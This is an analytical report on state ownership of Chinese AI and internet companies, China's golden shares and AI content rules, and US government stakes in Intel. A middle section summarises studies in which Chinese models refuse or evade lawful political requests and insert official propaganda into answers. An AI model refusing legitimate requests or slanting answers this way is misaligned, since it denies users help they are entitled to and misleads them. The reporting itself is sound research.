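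The amounts can be checked against a stock-exchange filing. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, told investors that a fund it had joined paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan (2.9 ÷ 0.008265), and two sums follow from it:

- The national fund's 980 million yuan would buy 0.28%, exactly what the company records show.
- Hangzhou Chengli's 8.52% would cost 29.9 billion yuan, almost exactly what is left of 51 billion after subtracting Liang's 20 billion and the national fund's 980 million.

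Jiang's source valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, but the national fund would then own less than 0.25%, so the lower valuation is probably right. The records, the filing and the leaked sums are consistent, which is a good reason to believe the press reports of who paid how much.

Tencent paid ten times as much as the national fund for about ten times the economic interest, roughly 2.8%, and received no votes. The state got no discount, but it did get stronger control rights and more freedom to sell.

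### What so small a vote can do

The national fund invested again in October. DeepSeek now has five registered shareholders, according to Chuanguan News's *Liang Wenfeng's Stake Diluted* (2026). A partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owns 49.70%, Liang owns 25.60% in his own name, the two investor partnerships own 17.27% and 7.04%, and the national fund owns 0.39%.

Liang manages both investor partnerships, one through a company he owns 99% of. Counting indirect holdings, he owns about 67.4% of DeepSeek, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek Closes New 100-Billion-Yuan Round* (2026). That figure implies he owns about 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he also directs how Ningbo Cheng'en votes, as seems likely, he controls every vote in DeepSeek except the national fund's 0.39%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a limited company's articles, issue new shares or merge, so the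 fund could not block any of these by voting against them.

The one exception is an odd case in which the national fund would have the deciding vote. Liang's own shares and the two investor partnerships together have 49.9% of the votes, and Ningbo Cheng'en has 49.7%, so neither side would have a majority if someone else took control of Ningbo Cheng'en. That could happen after a death or a bitter dispute, but it would be a strange reason for the fund to buy shares.

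The national fund's more valuable right is its right to information. Any shareholder in a Chinese limited company can read the board's resolutions and financial reports and ask to inspect the accounts. The fund is a shareholder of DeepSeek, while Tencent is only a partner in an entity that owns DeepSeek shares. *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Round Closes* (Yang, 2026) reports that investors in the October round got relatively little material about the company, so this difference matters. The fund could learn from the accounts where DeepSeek spends its money, but very little about how a model behaves. It may also lose the right to ask for them, because DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. To list, DeepSeek must become a joint-stock company, in which a shareholder needs a 3% stake to request the accounts.

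The fund also has some leverage because it is free to sell. Its stake is tiny, but other investors would notice if Beijing's own AI fund sold its shares. This advantage over the commercial investors may not last either, because their five-year lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists.

It is unclear why the fund got an exemption that Tencent did not. The fund may have asked for influence, or Liang may have wanted the state's name on the register. The fund may also have been unable to invest any other way, since some state investors have rules against holding shares through a vehicle that somebody else runs. Yang reports that one state investor stayed out of the October round because of such a rule. If the national fund has a similar rule, its votes may be a by-product of holding the shares directly, not an intended means of control.

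On present evidence, the fund's stake is close to passive, since no report mentions a board seat or a veto. Either could exist in a private shareholders' agreement, which public company records would not show, and DeepSeek has not published the terms.

### October 2026: more state money, on everyone else's terms

DeepSeek's second funding round came four months after the first and was twice its size. The table separates what company records and filings establish from what the press has reported.

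| | June 2026 | October 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51bn yuan | About 105.5bn yuan ($15.8bn) | Press |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 351bn yuan | About 615.5bn yuan | June: stock-exchange filing; October: press |
| National fund's payment | About 0.98bn yuan | About 1bn yuan | Press |
| National fund's stake afterwards | 0.28% | 0.39% | Company records |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% | Press |
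| Votes for investors in the partnerships | None | None | Press |
| Lock-up for those investors | Five years, or until a listing | Not reported | Press |

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported the jump from 2% to 27%, and Zhidx's *Details of Liang Wenfeng's 100-Billion-Yuan Round* (2026) relayed the details in Chinese. In June the national fund was, in effect, the only state investor. In October the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life joined it, each reportedly investing between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. SMIC, the state-owned chip manufacturer, also took part.

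Yang lists each investor's share of the new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. Multiplying that share by the partnership's 17.27% stake in DeepSeek gives the investor's indirect stake.

| State investor in October | Share of the partnership | Indirect stake in DeepSeek | Approximate payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | 8.0bn yuan |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% | 8.0bn yuan |
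| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% | 5.0bn yuan |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% | 3.0bn yuan |
| CICC, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 0.33% | 2.0bn yuan |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% | 1.7bn yuan |

With the national fund's 1 billion, these payments come to about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round. This total from company records matches The Information's figure if the SMIC-linked fund counts as state money. The total is rough because the fund linked to China Life may include private money, and some of the private funds in the round may themselves have state investors.

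State ownership did not get investors better terms at DeepSeek. State investors now have an economic interest of about 5% in the company but only 0.39% of the votes, all held by the national fund. China Mobile paid eight times as much as the national fund in October and got no votes.

The investors could not bargain either. Some passed requests to DeepSeek through fund managers, but a person familiar with the deal told Yang that the answer was almost always that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted the investors and turned down one whose money several fund managers had been competing for. It took state money without giving most of the investors any formal way to interfere as the fund managers in Colonnelli and colleagues' study feared.

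The national fund deliberately raised its stake. If it had bought none of the new shares, its holding would have fallen from 0.28% to 0.23%. It needed to buy 0.28% of them to keep its stake level, and it bought 0.93%. Its first billion yuan of shares had by then gained about 45% on paper, so an ordinary investor might also have bought more.

### Moonshot and Zhipu

State bodies also own parts of DeepSeek's rivals, usually through several smaller holdings. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, added shareholders in July 2026. Bianews' *Several State Funds Buy into Moonshot AI* (2026) names two of them, a Shanghai-based investment vehicle of the social security fund and a Shenzhen growth fund. Only the first investor's name makes clear that it is a state body.

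Moonshot's records show that the state is a shareholder but not the size of its stakes. The company's registered capital rose from 1 million to about 1.52 million yuan, so the new capital makes up about a third of the enlarged total. That is far too much to attribute to two funds alone, and the notice does not give each new shareholder's portion.

Two of DeepSeek's rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, whose state backers include the Haidian district funds, have already listed their shares. Zhidx reports that both companies' share prices fell sharply, partly because early investors sold once their lock-ups expired. DeepSeek's five-year lock-up protects it from similar selling pressure until it lists.

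### What changed at DeepSeek after the money came

The state's money probably did little to expand what DeepSeek could do. In June the state supplied 2% of the money. It supplied much more in October, but investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek would sell, even after DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion and then to 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If China Mobile had not invested, another investor would probably have taken its place. The state-backed firms in Beraja and colleagues' data were weaker at the start and may have needed the government's money far more.

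Chip purchases are a better test of state influence, because the AI fund's parent exists to build up China's semiconductor industry and might want DeepSeek to buy Chinese chips. But DeepSeek still appears to be planning to buy Nvidia hardware. Zhidx, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek doubled the size of its October round partly because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. DeepSeek may yet move towards Chinese chips, and SMIC and the memory maker CXMT are now among its investors. But rising Nvidia prices and US export controls would push it that way regardless of who owned its shares.

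The evidence from DeepSeek's products is more ambiguous. In May, before the first round closed, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent, according to Jiang's source. In July the company began hiring on a large scale for work that included AI agents, search and data for particular industries, which sounds more commercial. However, The Information had reported on 8 May, weeks before any investor paid, that DeepSeek was planning ways to earn revenue. Tencent and CATL also had far more money at stake than the state and more reason to want products that sell.

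The October funding is meant for model training, computing power and recruitment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), and DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Before it had any outside shareholders, DeepSeek had already said it needed these things.

Coverage of the two rounds contains no sign that DeepSeek has become less willing to release its models openly. However, there has been little time for a pattern to show, since its last major release before the first round, a preview of its V4 model, came out in April. DeepSeek, which was usually silent even before the state invested, never announced the June round and did not comment on the October one, so its public statements don't show whether its position has changed.

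Some of the new state shareholders may matter more as business partners than as investors. Yang reports that most of the industrial companies in the October round were interested in working with DeepSeek on technology and applications. China Mobile and China Telecom could choose whether to offer DeepSeek's models to their huge numbers of customers. If DeepSeek adapted a product to suit China Mobile, a contract would be a more likely cause than a 1.3% indirect stake with no votes.

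The national fund bought its stake well over a year after V3 and R1 had made DeepSeek a national champion, at a price that reflected its success. Anything about the company that already suited Beijing, such as its low costs or its standing abroad, is therefore a selection effect rather than a result of the stake. Only changes since June 2026 could be due to state steering. The clearest so far are that DeepSeek is hiring more people and buying more computing power, which it had planned to do whoever invested.

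## Golden shares and political control of content in China

Golden shares in Chinese internet platforms give the state a board seat for very little money, often with written powers over what the platform publishes. At DeepSeek, by contrast, the national AI fund paid almost 2 billion yuan for a tiny share of the votes and no reported veto.

### From a reform idea to the price of a licence

*China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study of company registers by the corporate-data firm Sayari, traces these "special management shares" to reform proposals that Xi Jinping made in 2013. The original, fairly liberal idea was that a government fund would take a small stake in a large media company, which could then raise money at home and abroad and compete internationally, while the state kept some influence.

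By 2016 officials were considering special management shares in private internet companies, and new rules on online publishing mentioned a requirement for them. Conventus Law (2016), a legal news site, warned that the requirement would be a problem for existing shareholders if the government enforced it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the government might give portals and apps news licences in return for at least 1% of their shares and a board seat. The state's representatives could block content but would stay out of other daily decisions. The same year, China's media regulator advised state groups buying such shares to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times republished in January 2023.

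The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote golden shares into its rules for online news in May 2017. Under Article 6, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), providers "meeting conditions shall be subject to a special management share system", with details to follow. The article covers only providers that meet conditions it does not spell out, although Sayari describes it as an order to all online news providers. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Internet News Information Service Industry Reshuffle* expected officials to judge licence applications without the detailed rules for some time.

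Some companies agreed to sell stakes before the details were settled. People.cn, the website of the Party's main newspaper, agreed to buy 1.5% of Tiexue, a nationalistic military forum, in a deal that would give it a director and the right to review everything on the site, PYMNTS reported. The news app Yidian Zixun sold 1% to Beijing's city internet regulator and a fund started by the CAC and the finance ministry. Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* describes a mid-level official who works in the app's office and can veto editorial decisions. People familiar with the two deals said both companies sold the stakes to get licences.

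### Why the state buys into the Chinese company

Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, shows why the state takes its stake in a company that few foreign investors have heard of. People who buy Weibo shares in New York or Hong Kong own part of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns no shares in Weimeng, the Beijing company that holds Weibo's internet content licence. According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, own 99% of Weimeng between them. Contracts require them to give their votes to a Weibo subsidiary, pledge their shares to it and sell it the shares when Chinese law allows. Weimeng also pays the subsidiary nearly all its profit in service fees.

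Companies use this arrangement, known as a variable interest entity, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. The CAC's 2017 rules bar foreign-invested companies from online news. Only a company established in China can get an online news licence, and its head and editor-in-chief must be Chinese citizens. A condition attached to the licence therefore has to bind the Chinese company.

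A stake in the listed parent would also give the state very little say. Weibo's controlling shareholder has shares with three votes each, so an ordinary investor with 1% of the parent's shares would have about 0.6% of the votes. The state's 1% of Weimeng comes with special rights and is not covered by the contracts in which the other shareholders, four employees, signed away their votes. Weibo acknowledges that it cannot vote the state's shares, buy them under the contracts or have the holder pledge them. The state's vehicle is therefore the only shareholder in Weimeng that can vote against Weibo's wishes.

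The state's financial interest matters much less. Its vehicle is entitled to 1% of Weimeng's dividends, but Weibo's subsidiary sets the fees that determine how much profit Weimeng has left to distribute.

### What 1% buys

| Platform | Date | State buyer | Stake and price | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiexue | 2017 | People.cn | 1.5%, 7.2m yuan | A director; review of all content |
| Yidian Zixun | 2017 | Beijing internet regulator and a CAC-linked fund | 1%, 70m yuan | A special director with an editorial veto |
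| Weibo | April 2020 | CAC-linked fund | 1%, 10.7m yuan | One of three directors; vetoes over some content matters and financings |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | CAC-linked fund and two other state groups | 1%, 2m yuan | One of three directors; a veto over the choice of editor-in-chief; control of a content safety committee |
| Kuaishou | 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 1% | A director; no veto, according to the company |
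| Alibaba's video and browser unit | January 2023 | CAC-linked fund | 1% | A new director; otherwise unknown |
| Tencent unit | October 2023 | CAC-linked company | Small stake | Unknown |

Weibo gives the best official description of these powers. The state shareholder may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and has "veto rights over certain matters related to content decision, and certain future financings". Weibo does not say which content matters this covers or whether the state has ever used the veto.

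ByteDance's terms are clearer because the Financial Times obtained the documents. The state's director is Wu Shugang, a Party official who used to run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu has a say in the Chinese unit's strategy, investments, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on its top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote Wu on some of these matters, but Wu has more control over content. The company cannot appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief without Wu's approval, and Wu can chair the content safety committee or choose who does.

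In a June letter, TikTok (2022) told nine US senators that the state's purchase of a stake in ByteDance's Chinese unit "was necessary for the purpose of obtaining a news license in China" for apps such as Douyin and Toutiao. It added that the unit has no ownership of or control over any TikTok entity. The senators had asked what role the board seat played in decisions at ByteDance, but the letter did not mention Wu's powers over content. Sayari cites press reports of a different motive, keeping control of TikTok's algorithm after the Trump administration tried to force a sale. The two motives are compatible, but the powers in the published bylaws concern ByteDance's media platforms in China.

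The state apparently paid face value, not a market price, for its 1% stake in the ByteDance unit. KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok owner ByteDance* reports that the unit raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan when the state invested, and the state's 2 million yuan is exactly 1% of the new total. Yidian Zixun, a far smaller business, had charged 35 times as much for the same percentage.

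Companies seem to care who holds the share. In early 2023 Tencent was pushing for a state body from Shenzhen, its home city, and the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. Neither would have had reason to do so if the share were a formality. Tencent apparently failed, since Sayari found that the buyer nine months later was a Beijing company whose officers also appear at the entities holding the Alibaba and ByteDance stakes.

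### CIIF's other investments and the AI start-ups

The CAC-linked fund in most of these deals is the China Internet Investment Fund (CIIF), which the regulator and the finance ministry founded in 2017. It also makes ordinary investments. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, in Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* (2022), counted more than 40 technology firms in its portfolio, including the AI company SenseTime, the podcast firm Ximalaya and the truck-hailing company Full Truck Alliance. Zhang concluded that most of these stakes did not appear to be golden shares, so a CIIF stake alone does not establish that the fund has special powers.

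No golden share in a Chinese generative AI start-up has been documented. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by the corporate-data firm WireScreen, traced the owners of DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu in August 2026. It found that 18 government bodies together own 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company, led by the national social security fund with 7.4%. All of them invest through funds or partnerships. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University, also a state institution, owns another 3.5%. These stakes are much larger than a golden share, but WireScreen describes no special rights attached to them.

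A golden share could still exist unnoticed, because Chinese registers do not label them. Sayari says researchers instead look for clues such as a 1% stake, a state-owned holder and the sudden appointment of a director from a regulator or state broadcaster. WireScreen was also still waiting for StepFun's new register, because StepFun had changed its legal form in April.

Golden shares reach companies that build AI models, including ByteDance (Doubao), Alibaba (Qwen) and Tencent. But the Alibaba stake is in the unit behind the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb, and published accounts of ByteDance's bylaws mention Douyin and Toutiao, not Doubao. It is unknown whether any state director has a say over a chatbot.

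### What happened after the deals

Some people in the industry expected companies to benefit from having a state shareholder. A person familiar with the Tiexue deal told reporters that every company would eventually have to accept one, and that those who moved early would gain an advantage. Angela Zhang illustrates the argument with the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC advised Didi to complete a cybersecurity review before listing in New York. Didi listed anyway in June 2021, and within days the CAC opened an investigation that contributed to its delisting. A state director might have vetoed the listing and saved Didi's investors a great deal of money.

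Weibo's experience is the best evidence against the view that a state stake protects a company from regulators. Between January and November 2021 the CAC fined Weibo 44 times, for a total of just over $2 million, although a CAC-backed director already sat on Weimeng's board. In December it summoned Weibo's executives, fined the company again and reprimanded them over content moderation. Weibo's shares fell almost 10% that day, so investors evidently did not think the state's 1% stake protected the company.

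The fines also suggest that the director had not brought Weibo's moderation up to the CAC's standard, though nobody knows how many fines Weibo would have received without the director. Angela Zhang argues that a golden share gives the state a say only in what the board discusses, while regulators mostly punish everyday conduct. Her argument fits Weibo better than ByteDance. ByteDance's bylaws, published after she wrote, give the state's director power over the editor-in-chief and the safety committee.

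Full Truck Alliance also had money from CIIF, yet the CAC announced a surprise cybersecurity review of the company two weeks after it listed in New York. CIIF's stake was probably an ordinary one rather than a golden share, so the case shows only that investment from the regulator's fund does not guarantee protection. Other departments have even less reason to hold back, since an antitrust official gains nothing from the CAC's shares.

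Finance researchers have used share prices to study Party influence in state-owned enterprises. *Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Control Shift in SOEs* (2025), for example, examines a reform that moved board-level decisions to the Party. The same method would be hard to apply to golden shares because their terms come out late, if at all. The state bought into ByteDance in April 2021, but the public did not learn the state director's powers until January 2023, and ByteDance's shares were not listed. There is also little evidence on how golden shares affect investment. Wu has a say over acquisitions, but the accounts of golden-share deals do not name a purchase that a state director blocked.

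The timing also makes the effect of these stakes hard to isolate. The Financial Times noted that Beijing was buying more of them while it abandoned large fines because of a weak economy. If Alibaba or Tencent had an easier time after 2022, the general retreat from the crackdown explains it at least as well as the state's new stakes do.

The effect on licences is better documented, because companies accepted the state's stakes to get licences. But the state can demand that trade because it controls the licences. A regulator that can refuse a licence could ask for an approved editor without owning a stake in the company.

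### Rules that need no shares

The CAC already has some control over online news without golden shares. Its 2017 rules require every online news provider to appoint an editor-in-chief with overall responsibility for content and to report the appointment to the authorities. Licences expire after three years, and a provider that changes its editor or its shareholders must go back to the office that issued the licence. Fines are small, at most 30,000 yuan, but officials can also suspend a site's news updates. At ByteDance, the golden share adds a veto over the editor's appointment and an official who attends board meetings.

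ByteDance also had a Party committee. According to Sayari's records, the committee's secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also the company's editor-in-chief when Wu joined the board. The state's new shareholder gained a veto over the editor-in-chief position.

Since August 2023, generative AI services have had to follow separate CAC rules, which Pan and Xu summarise in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before launch. The CAC counted 238 registered services in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian affairs,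 reports 611 registered services and 306 apps by November 2025.

CEIAS also describes the test, in which a developer submits 2,000 questions covering the risks listed in the standards, with political content prominent among them. The model must handle at least 90% acceptably, by refusing or by answering within official limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Companies most likely write those harmless questions themselves, so a model can pass while refusing many innocent questions that merely sound political. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

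The CAC also enforces the rules after launch. Pan and Xu quote its report that during a 2025 campaign the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved the filters that block sensitive content. Baichuan is not among the companies with documented golden shares. If the regulator's account is accurate, the CAC changed how Baichuan trains its models without needing a director on its board.

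### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In a 2026 study, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate imprisoned in China, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole difference.

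None of the four Chinese developers in Pan and Xu's study has a documented golden share, and no state body is known to have owned part of DeepSeek in 2025, when they tested it. ChatGLM refused least and was the only one of the four models released before the 2023 rules took effect. This suggests that the rules matter, but ChatGLM is a single model with university roots, and Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish a cause.

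Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi together refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of the foreign ones, so some of the caution is not unique to Chinese companies.

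The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express a view (60% versus 33%). Even when the mobilisation was in support of the government, they refused 54% of requests. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also prioritised suppressing mobilisation over suppressing opinions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of answers evaded the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English, so counting only refusals understates the control.

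Most users rarely encounter these controls. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, which tracked a wide range of subjects from July to September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The refusals were heavily concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China.

The CEIAS study gives results for each developer, which allows a rough comparison by owner. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. Another AI model, Claude, scored how far official Chinese rhetoric had displaced the answer. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon began praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows how often rhetoric displaced the answer to a significant degree on the ten most affected topics.

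| Model | State stake in the developer | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 18.1% through funds, as of August | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None known at the time | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua's 3.5% | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | Golden share in a media unit | About 14% | About 14% |

The models' use of official rhetoric does not track state ownership. DeepSeek, with no known state shareholder, inserted it far more often than Qwen, even though the state holds a golden share in another unit of Qwen's parent company. Moonshot has the most state capital and the highest rate, but some of its state investors arrived in July, after the test. The order changes completely on questions about Taiwan itself, where Qwen gave censored answers 97.5% of the time and GLM-5 50%. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, through a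 service that sends requests to various hosts, so some of the differences may come from a host's settings. Even without these limits, a test of four models could not separate the effect of ownership from the companies' other differences.

Ownership alone cannot explain why GLM-5 went from 8% to 62% when the questions were in Mandarin, since its shareholders were the same. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The most likely reason is that much of the Chinese text the models learned from had already passed through China's censors and state media. Yet Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than whether the model came from China, so the training data is unlikely to be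 the only cause.

One result fits the idea that golden shares affect content. Liu and colleagues also asked the four Chinese models to classify political requests without helping with them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi classified every request, but Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, always on requests about organising people in China. Doubao is made by ByteDance, where the state's director has the strongest known powers over content. But ByteDance also runs China's most popular short-video app and has had years of trouble with censors, which could have made it just as cautious without Wu on the board.

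## The US government's shares and vetoes since 2025

Chinese golden shares give officials a director, and often a veto, for very little money. The US government's largest holding gives it little control despite its size. The Commerce Department owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board and must normally vote as the board recommends. The US government does have one golden share, in the steelmaker US Steel, and within three months of getting it threatened to use it. Most of its other stakes are in companies that make things AI depends on, such as chips, minerals and electricity. It has no stakes in frontier developers, though politicians have proposed public ownership of part of OpenAI.

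### Thirty deals, thirty-seven deals or forty companies

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, keeps the fullest public record of the portfolio. In late July 2026 its tracker listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. On 30 July, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) put the total at 37 deals worth $27.6 billion. The difference comes from one announcement that week, when Commerce disclosed letters of intent to put $874 million into seven chip companies, raising CFR's count of Commerce deals from 17 to 24. A letter of intent sets out what both sides expect to sign later, so the total includes shares that the government does not own yet.

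The libertarian Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals. It includes pending deals and unexercised warrants but leaves out the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), because Congress expressly allowed that agency to buy minority stakes. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026) uses Cato's figure of 40 companies.

These dollar totals are well above the roughly $10 billion that CSIS counted as committed in exchange for shares. Loans may explain some of the gap, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* reports that half of the first 16 deals involved debt as well as equity. Intel's $8.9 billion is about a third of CFR's total.

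Of the 37 deals counted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the Commerce Department has 24, the Defense Department seven, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) six and the Energy Department two, with some apparently shared between agencies. Only the DFC, a government bank that Congress designed to finance projects abroad, has clear legal authority among these four to own shares. Congress has since raised its investment ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion. The Small Business Administration also has such authority, and Congress supported In-Q-Tel, the venture firm that the CIA started. According to CFR, the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments justify taking shares in exchange for grants under the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States, and other supply-chain laws.

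### How Intel's grants became shares

Under a November 2024 agreement, Intel was to receive CHIPS Act grants as it reached project milestones. By August 2025 the government had paid $2.2 billion and had yet to pay another $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chipmaking programme.

In early August President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on 11 August. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's account of what followed, which draws on court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit. A Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not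 predict. He also urged Intel to consider how much the administration's goodwill could help it, for instance in winning customers. Minutes of the board's discussion describe the proposed terms as unattractive "in their current form". The directors approved the deal two days later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a friendlier account. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, Lutnick said Tan had told him he did not want billions in CHIPS Act handouts. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Whoever is right, before Commerce owned any Intel shares, it was using its power over money it had already promised the company.

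Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, 9.9% of the company, in return for the outstanding $8.87 billion, or $20.47 a share. Two weeks later the shares were trading at $24.61, making the block worth about $10.7 billion. Commerce received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments. If Intel doesn't receive some of those payments, for any reason, Commerce still gets half of the shares tied to them without paying for them.

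The deal also removed most of the conditions on the old grant. Intel no longer has to reach project milestones, share unusually high cash flow from the subsidised projects or follow Commerce's workforce policies beyond what the law requires. It still may not spend the money on dividends or buybacks, and still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on research with certain foreign entities. On paper, Washington had more say over what Intel built when it was giving grants than it has as the owner of a tenth of the company. *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF the day before the deal, argued that taking equity would dilute the grants' purpose of making it affordable to build chips in America.

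The warrant is the one term aimed at Intel's strategy. It lets Commerce buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, falls below 51% within five years. Two weeks before the deal, four former Intel directors had urged the company to spin off its factories, Fortune (2025) reported.

In early September 2025, exercising the warrant would have earned the government about $1.1 billion at other shareholders' expense (240.5 million × $4.61). By July 2026 the government's 433.3 million shares were worth $42 billion, or about $97 each. At that price, exercising the warrant would earn it about $18.5 billion, ignoring the effect of the new shares on the price. The rise in Intel's share price has made it far more expensive for the company to give up control of its factories, though the contract has not changed.

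Washington could keep Intel in control of its foundry without owning shares. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the original grant agreement required Intel to keep at least 50.1% of the foundry if it became a separate private company. The warrant replaced that requirement with a financial penalty for giving up control.

### What changed at Intel afterwards

Intel's executives spend more time with Commerce than the contract requires, and share information to which the government has no contractual right. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, relays a Wall Street Journal report of 10 July that Tan travels to Washington about once a month and regularly phones Lutnick about customers and progress. Intel's finance chief briefs Commerce's lead official on chips, Bill Frauenhofer, every quarter. Frauenhofer's staff meet Intel executives in Washington and California to follow the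 company's new manufacturing technology. Commerce is also pushing Intel to expand its advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit, in New Mexico.

Intel has also adapted to the government's stake. Tan made the head of government affairs report directly to him, and in December 2025 the company announced that one of Trump's economic advisers would take the job, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025).

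The larger changes are in Intel's customers and investors. For most of them there is an explanation that does not involve the government's shares.

| Change at Intel | Sign of Washington's influence | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank invests $2 billion, August 2025 | Little, since SoftBank agreed to it days before the government's deal | A bet on AI chips |
| Nvidia invests $5 billion and orders custom data-centre chips, September 2025 | It followed within weeks of the government's stake | Nvidia's AI chips need processors to work alongside them |
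| SpaceX brings Intel into its "Terafab" chip project, April 2026 | The Journal counts it among the deals the White House helped along | SpaceX wants chips in very large volumes |
| Apple agrees to work with Intel, June 2026 | Trump and Lutnick asked for it during tariff talks | A second source of chips besides Taiwan's TSMC |
| Spending shifts from new factories to equipment | Commerce had dropped the construction milestones | Strong demand for laptop and data-centre processors |

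The Apple deal is the best evidence that Washington changed Intel's business. In summer 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against a planned 100% tariff on imported chips. Officials told the Journal that during those talks Trump and Lutnick asked Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple got an exemption from the tariff after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more in the United States. Trump announced the partnership in June 2026 (Mion, 2026, *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*). A person familiar with the plans told the Journal that Intel would make chips for Mac laptops and iPhones.

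The tariff gave the government leverage over Apple, and would have done so without the Intel stake. The stake may still have influenced officials' choice of which company to help. A government that only wanted more American production could have sent Apple to TSMC, which also makes chips in Arizona. But Trump had reasons to favour a company with American owners even if the government held no shares in it.

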